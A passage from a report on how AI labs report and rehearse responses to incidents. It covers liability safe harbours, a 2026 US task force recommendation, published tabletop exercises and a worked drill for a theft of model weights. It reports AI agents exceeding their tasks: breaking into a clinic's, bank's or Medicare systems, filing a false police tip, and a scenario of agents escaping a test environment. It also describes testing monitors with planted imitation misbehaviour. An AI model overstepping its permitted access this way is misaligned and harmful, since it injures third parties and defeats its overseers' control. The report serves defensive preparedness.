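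Aviation offers some evidence that this works. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident, and their company had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA run it from 1976.

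NASA removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, although this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The programme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 a new law promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to air traffic controllers and other aviation staff who reported an incident within 72 hours. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't explain the whole increase. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to AI labs, because a controller who makes a mistake mainly fears punishment, while a lab also fears lawsuits and the loss of customers.

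Experience in cybersecurity is less encouraging. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that sharing of technical signs of attacks through CISA's automated system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. The protections in the 2015 information-sharing law had not changed, so they were not enough to keep people sharing. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warned that a lapse in the protections could materially change how companies weigh the risks of disclosure, which is a reasonable prediction but not evidence of how companies have behaved.

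A safe harbour could also excuse negligence. Suppose a lab runs a badly isolated test and its agent breaks into a clinic's computers. If prompt reporting removed all liability, the lab could report the break-in the same afternoon and owe the clinic nothing. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only the report. The clinic's lawyers couldn't use it as evidence, but they could still use server logs and witnesses to show that the lab had been careless.

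The British parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists incident reporting and "liability and redress" as separate gaps in regulation. Keeping them separate makes sense, because a victim's compensation shouldn't depend on how quickly the lab reported the incident.

The protection would also help victims more if a lab could lose it by waiting too long to report. If the limit were 72 hours after detection, for instance, a lab's own lawyers would have a strong reason to want the report sent early. Lawmakers would have to require a minimum level of monitoring too, because otherwise the limit might give labs a reason not to look for incidents.

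### The recommendation of 12 November

The US administration has moved towards legal protection, but it is unclear whom it wants to protect. On 12 November 2026, the SI Force recommended that federal agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months. Semafor first reported on the meeting. Bloomberg then cited an unnamed official, who said that the standards agencies use to decide whether to act against a company may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk relays both reports.

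Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit:

| Account | Who would get relief |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg, as relayed by Al-Shorouk | AI companies, to encourage them to report serious incidents |
| Geller | Companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed |
| CNA | Operators of critical infrastructure that report weaknesses and attacks |
| LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) | AI companies whose models carry out attacks |

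The evidence suggests that the relief is mainly for victims. CNA's account draws on a statement from an administration spokesperson, and Geller quotes the argument that organisations that had reasonable protections "only a short time ago" now face a different level of risk. That argument applies much better to a bank that an AI agent has broken into than to the lab that built the agent. Relief for victims could still help labs find out about incidents sooner, because a bank that doesn't fear a penalty is more likely to ask publicly whose agent attacked it.

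If the recommendation does cover labs, it is a sharp change from October, when the SI Force called notifying victims and repairing harm a critical national security duty that was "not optional", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force's chair, Jay Clayton, said a company whose AI product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. A lab's lawyers could cite either position when advising whether to make a frank report.

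The relief would be limited in any case, because federal agencies can hold back their own penalties but can't stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. As described so far, the recommendation also doesn't appear to require companies to report an incident within a set time, or at all, in return for the relief.

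## How are these channels tested?

Legal protection might make a lab more willing to send a warning, but the warning still has to reach someone who can act on it. The number on the emergency list may belong to an employee who has left, or the person who answers may not know what to do about an AI agent. A lab can find these problems before an emergency only by testing its plan.

### Four kinds of test

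| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-tree check | Someone rings every emergency contact without notice | Which numbers work and who answers at night | Whether the people who answer can decide anything |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through a simulated incident | Who believes they have authority, and where the plan has gaps | Whether the tools work and how long each step takes |
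| Live drill | Staff respond for real, with chat, email or logins switched off | Whether backup channels work, and actual times | Whether outsiders would understand the message and act on it |
| Joint exercise | A cloud provider, agencies or possible victims take part | Whether a warning reaches someone outside who can use it | How the night shift would cope, if only senior people attend |

A call-tree check takes less than an hour. Suppose a lab needs five people to respond to a theft, and each has a 70% chance of answering the phone at 3 am. The chance that all five answer is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If each has a deputy who is equally likely to answer, the chance of filling all five roles rises to 62%, and with two deputies each it is 87%. (This assumes that people miss calls independently, which fails if they are all on the same flight to a company retreat.)

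Tabletop exercises depend on what participants believe about their own systems. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software code, accidentally deleted a production database, and the company discovered that its regular backups had been failing. The backup system had emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server had rejected them. Before this, a GitLab engineer in a tabletop exercise could have said in good faith that staff would hear about a failed backup. SANS, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did this "for real rather than on paper".

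Live drills would catch that kind of mistake, but they can also cause damage. Switching off logins might interrupt a training run, and an outsider might take a practice message for a real one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise labs to have both people and AI systems attack their control measures before relying on them. They advise doing this with AI systems only where an agent that exceeded its task couldn't harm critical systems. Otherwise, an agent asked to play the thief in a drill might cause a real control incident.

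### The exercises on record

The US government held its first AI security exercise with industry on 13 June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The JCDC ran it to prepare the playbook that labs can now use to report attacks. CISA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business among the participants, along with the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, the exercise focused on what counts as an AI incident, what information participants should share, and how companies and government could work together. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

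The most useful result was probably a better list of contacts. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) quotes Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, as saying the exercise helped CISA learn whom to call at companies after an AI incident, and companies learn whom to call in government. Cisco, another participant, said it helped build trust between the two sides and recommended regular exercises. These are participants' impressions, and CISA doesn't appear to have published which steps failed or how long each step took.

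Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco later that year. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. The agency has posted the first scenario, but no after-action report (an account of what went well and badly) seems to be public for either exercise. CISA did publish one, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), for a general cyber exercise the same year.

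In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, runs a much shorter role-play exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a scenario in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, while officials are using the tool to judge a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario has no attacker, which is consistent with In-Q-Tel's finding that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 were unintentional. Those incidents included discrimination and user error, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a lab should expect theft, but it is a good reason to rehearse malfunctions as well as attacks.

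Brennen recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. An exercise can test whether such a plan covers the decisions staff will face, such as whether to watch an intruder first or intervene at once.

RAND has published much more about what happened in its exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they prioritized identifying the attacker quickly. They also wanted secure communications that would survive the attack, and a plan for finding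 and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the US had not done the thinking needed for such a plan.

The players' wish for secure communications is sensible, but nobody in the exercise had to get a message through without them. RAND also chose an extreme case, in which the agents had already spread around the world, and almost any existing plan would look inadequate in that scenario.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario closer to the misuse cases that labs already see. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran it with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.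 In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so the government could no longer limit the damage by putting pressure on one company.

Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding. They also had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

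Labs have revealed much less about their own exercises. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that the company's teams work through different scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Fakti.bg's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis*. Executives were discussing scenarios that included a swarm of agents escaping a test environment, but much of the reported planning concerned the political and public reaction. A lab could rehearse its response to that reaction without practising how to contact a company whose systems its agents had entered.

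The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says it helps officials test how existing AI laws would work in national security crises.

| Exercise | Length | Participants | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC, Reston, 2024 | 4 hours | More than 50 specialists | The scenario, but apparently no after-action report |
| JCDC, San Francisco, 2024 | Not stated | AI companies, infrastructure operators, agencies | The finished playbook, but apparently no after-action report |
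| In-Q-Tel role play | 60 minutes | Not stated | The scenario and general guidance, but apparently no results |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, 2025 report | 2 hours, run four times | 10 to 16 in each run | Findings |
| RAND Europe and partners, 2026 report | Not stated, run three times | 15 to 20 senior officials in each run | Findings |
| OpenAI's internal exercises | Not stated | Staff | Only that they take place |
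| The Future Society's work with officials | Not stated | US and European officials | Only that it takes place |

### A worked exercise for a theft of weights

None of these organisers appears to have published how long participants took to make a phone call. A lab could measure that by turning the imagined theft into a live drill. The following version starts at 2 am on a night that only the facilitator and the head of security know about. A dummy file stands in for the weights, every message begins with the word "exercise", and the cloud provider has agreed to take part sometime that month.

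| Time | What the facilitator introduces | Expected message | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | An alert shows an employee's account copying weight files | Responder to incident commander, by phone: "I've cut the connection. I don't know who was using the account." | Minutes to cut the connection; minutes to declare an incident |
| 02:15 | A screenshot suggests that an outsider can read the security team's chat | Commander to all responders, by phone: "Stop using chat and email. Join the line on your printed card." | Share of contacts reached within 15 minutes; messages still sent by chat |
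| 02:30 | Door records place the account's owner, a security engineer, in the building | Commander to an investigator, a lawyer, human resources and one executive: "The account's owner may be involved. Don't contact her or her manager." | Number of people told who didn't need to know |
| 02:45 | The cloud provider is due to delete its network records at 04:00 | Engineer to the provider's duty desk: "Keep everything since midnight and block these addresses. Ring us back on the number in our contract." | Minutes to the first outside call; minutes until the provider confirms |
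| 07:00 | A journalist has heard about the theft and will publish at 08:00 | Press officer to journalist: "We're investigating a security incident and have told the FBI. We'll say more by noon." | Whether the FBI really heard first; claims that the decision log doesn't support |

The lab can use the size of the file to help set a target for the first event. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief needs about 17 minutes to copy a quarter of the 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model. If the alert comes five minutes into the transfer, the responder has about 12 minutes to cut the connection before the thief has that quarter. The lab can base its target for the first outside call on its last result. In the decision log for the imagined theft, the lab took 40 minutes to call the cloud provider, so 20 would be a reasonable aim for the next attempt.

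The share of contacts reached can be misleading by itself. If 11 of 12 people answer, the lab scores 92%, but the missing person may be the only one who can approve something. The lab should also count the roles that nobody filled.

The facilitator could also plant a rumour that a foreign state is responsible and see whether anyone repeats it as fact in a message. The exercise needs someone who knows the model well, because the FBI will ask what the model can do. In the programme for NIST's May workshop, Saul points out that engineers with this knowledge may never have taken part in an incident response, and recommends including them in tabletop exercises.

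A team may do well in one exercise only because its best commander was on duty. On the next run, the facilitator could test this by announcing that the commander is on a plane and can't be reached.

### How often should a lab test its plan?

The October guidance recommends that labs run drills and simulations of control incidents, covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, but doesn't specify how often. Anthropic's 2025 promise to rehearse its response to a theft of model weights didn't specify how often either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but not to practise those responses.

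Financial regulators have stricter testing rules. New York's Department of Financial Services requires the companies it supervises to test their incident response plans at least once a year, with all the staff and managers critical to the response. The state's new AI office will sit in the same department, so it could adopt the same rule if its powers allow. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, most banks and other financial firms must test their crisis communication plans. They must also test their response and recovery plans every year and after substantive changes to critical systems. For a lab, a comparable change would be hiring a new testing contractor or training a much more capable model.

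A year is too long to wait between checks of an emergency contact list. Suppose a lab has ten emergency contacts and each has a 20% chance of leaving or changing jobs within a year. The chance that the whole list is still correct is about 83% after a month, but only 0.8^10, or about 11%, after a year. A monthly call-tree check would therefore be worthwhile, while a live drill that involves outsiders might be realistic only once or twice a year.

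### Do exercises improve performance?

*Train as you fight* (2026), an opinion piece by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that checklists and response plans aren't enough, and that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find weaknesses they have overlooked. The argument is plausible, but the evidence from ordinary cybersecurity is mixed.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2022 found that breaches cost an average of $2.66 million less at companies that had an incident response team and tested their plan than at companies that had neither a team nor a tested plan. Testing may not have caused the saving, since companies that test their plans probably also have better monitoring and more staff. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells incident response services.

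Experiments are rarer. In one of the largest, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. Resisting a deceptive email is a different skill from running an incident, so the result may not carry over to response drills. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a drill worked because everyone attended.

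Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows more directly what drills can and can't do. A faulty command during maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix the problem also stopped working. Facebook had long run drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and its engineers said this experience helped them bring services back without overloading them. But they had never rehearsed losing the entire network. This is the company's own account, though it had little reason to invent a gap in its preparation. The drills helped with the part of the emergency that resembled them, so the value of a lab's drills depends heavily on the scenarios it chooses.

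### Rehearsed weaknesses and real ones

Several weaknesses that players found in exercises also appeared in the incidents of 2026.

| Weakness | In the exercises | In real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear thresholds | European officials debated whether they faced a crisis | OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert |
| Unknown attacker | Robot Insurgency players couldn't choose a response | Hugging Face announced its breach four days before it learned whose agents were responsible |
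| Reliance on the lab | Officials had only the developer's account of the risks | The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic |
| Wrong or missing contacts | The first JCDC exercise helped participants find the right people | OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public mailbox |
| Slow detection | The published scenarios mostly start once an attack is known | Detection took 72 of the 81 days before Anthropic told the police |

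The contacts made through exercises are the most disappointing case. OpenAI took part in the Reston exercise two years before the Medicare breach, and Australia's national cyber security centre observed it. Yet OpenAI emailed Services Australia's mailbox, and the centre heard from the agency five days later. People may have changed jobs since 2024, and the JCDC had rehearsed an attack on an AI system rather than one by a lab's agent on somebody else. Participants at NIST's workshop in May 2026 discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov, but only a month before the breach.

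Detection is harder to rehearse in a meeting because the facilitator usually has to tell the players that something is wrong. A lab could instead plant harmless imitations of an agent's misbehaviour in its test records and measure how long its monitors or reviewers take to find them. This would also check whether a search is complete. If Anthropic had planted a few imitation break-ins in every batch of transcripts before its July search, it could have identified the batch it overlooked by checking which imitations nobody had found.

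The people who receive warnings need practice too. SANS suggests that companies check whether their plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to ask for and what they owe their own customers. A lab could test its reporting desk by having someone call on a Saturday night, posing as a victim who has only a server name and a time. The lab would measure how long the caller waits for an answer from someone who has searched the logs. Government agencies could test their security mailboxes the same way. At Services Australia, a test message sent at 2:42 one morning would have shown that staff checked the inbox only once a day.
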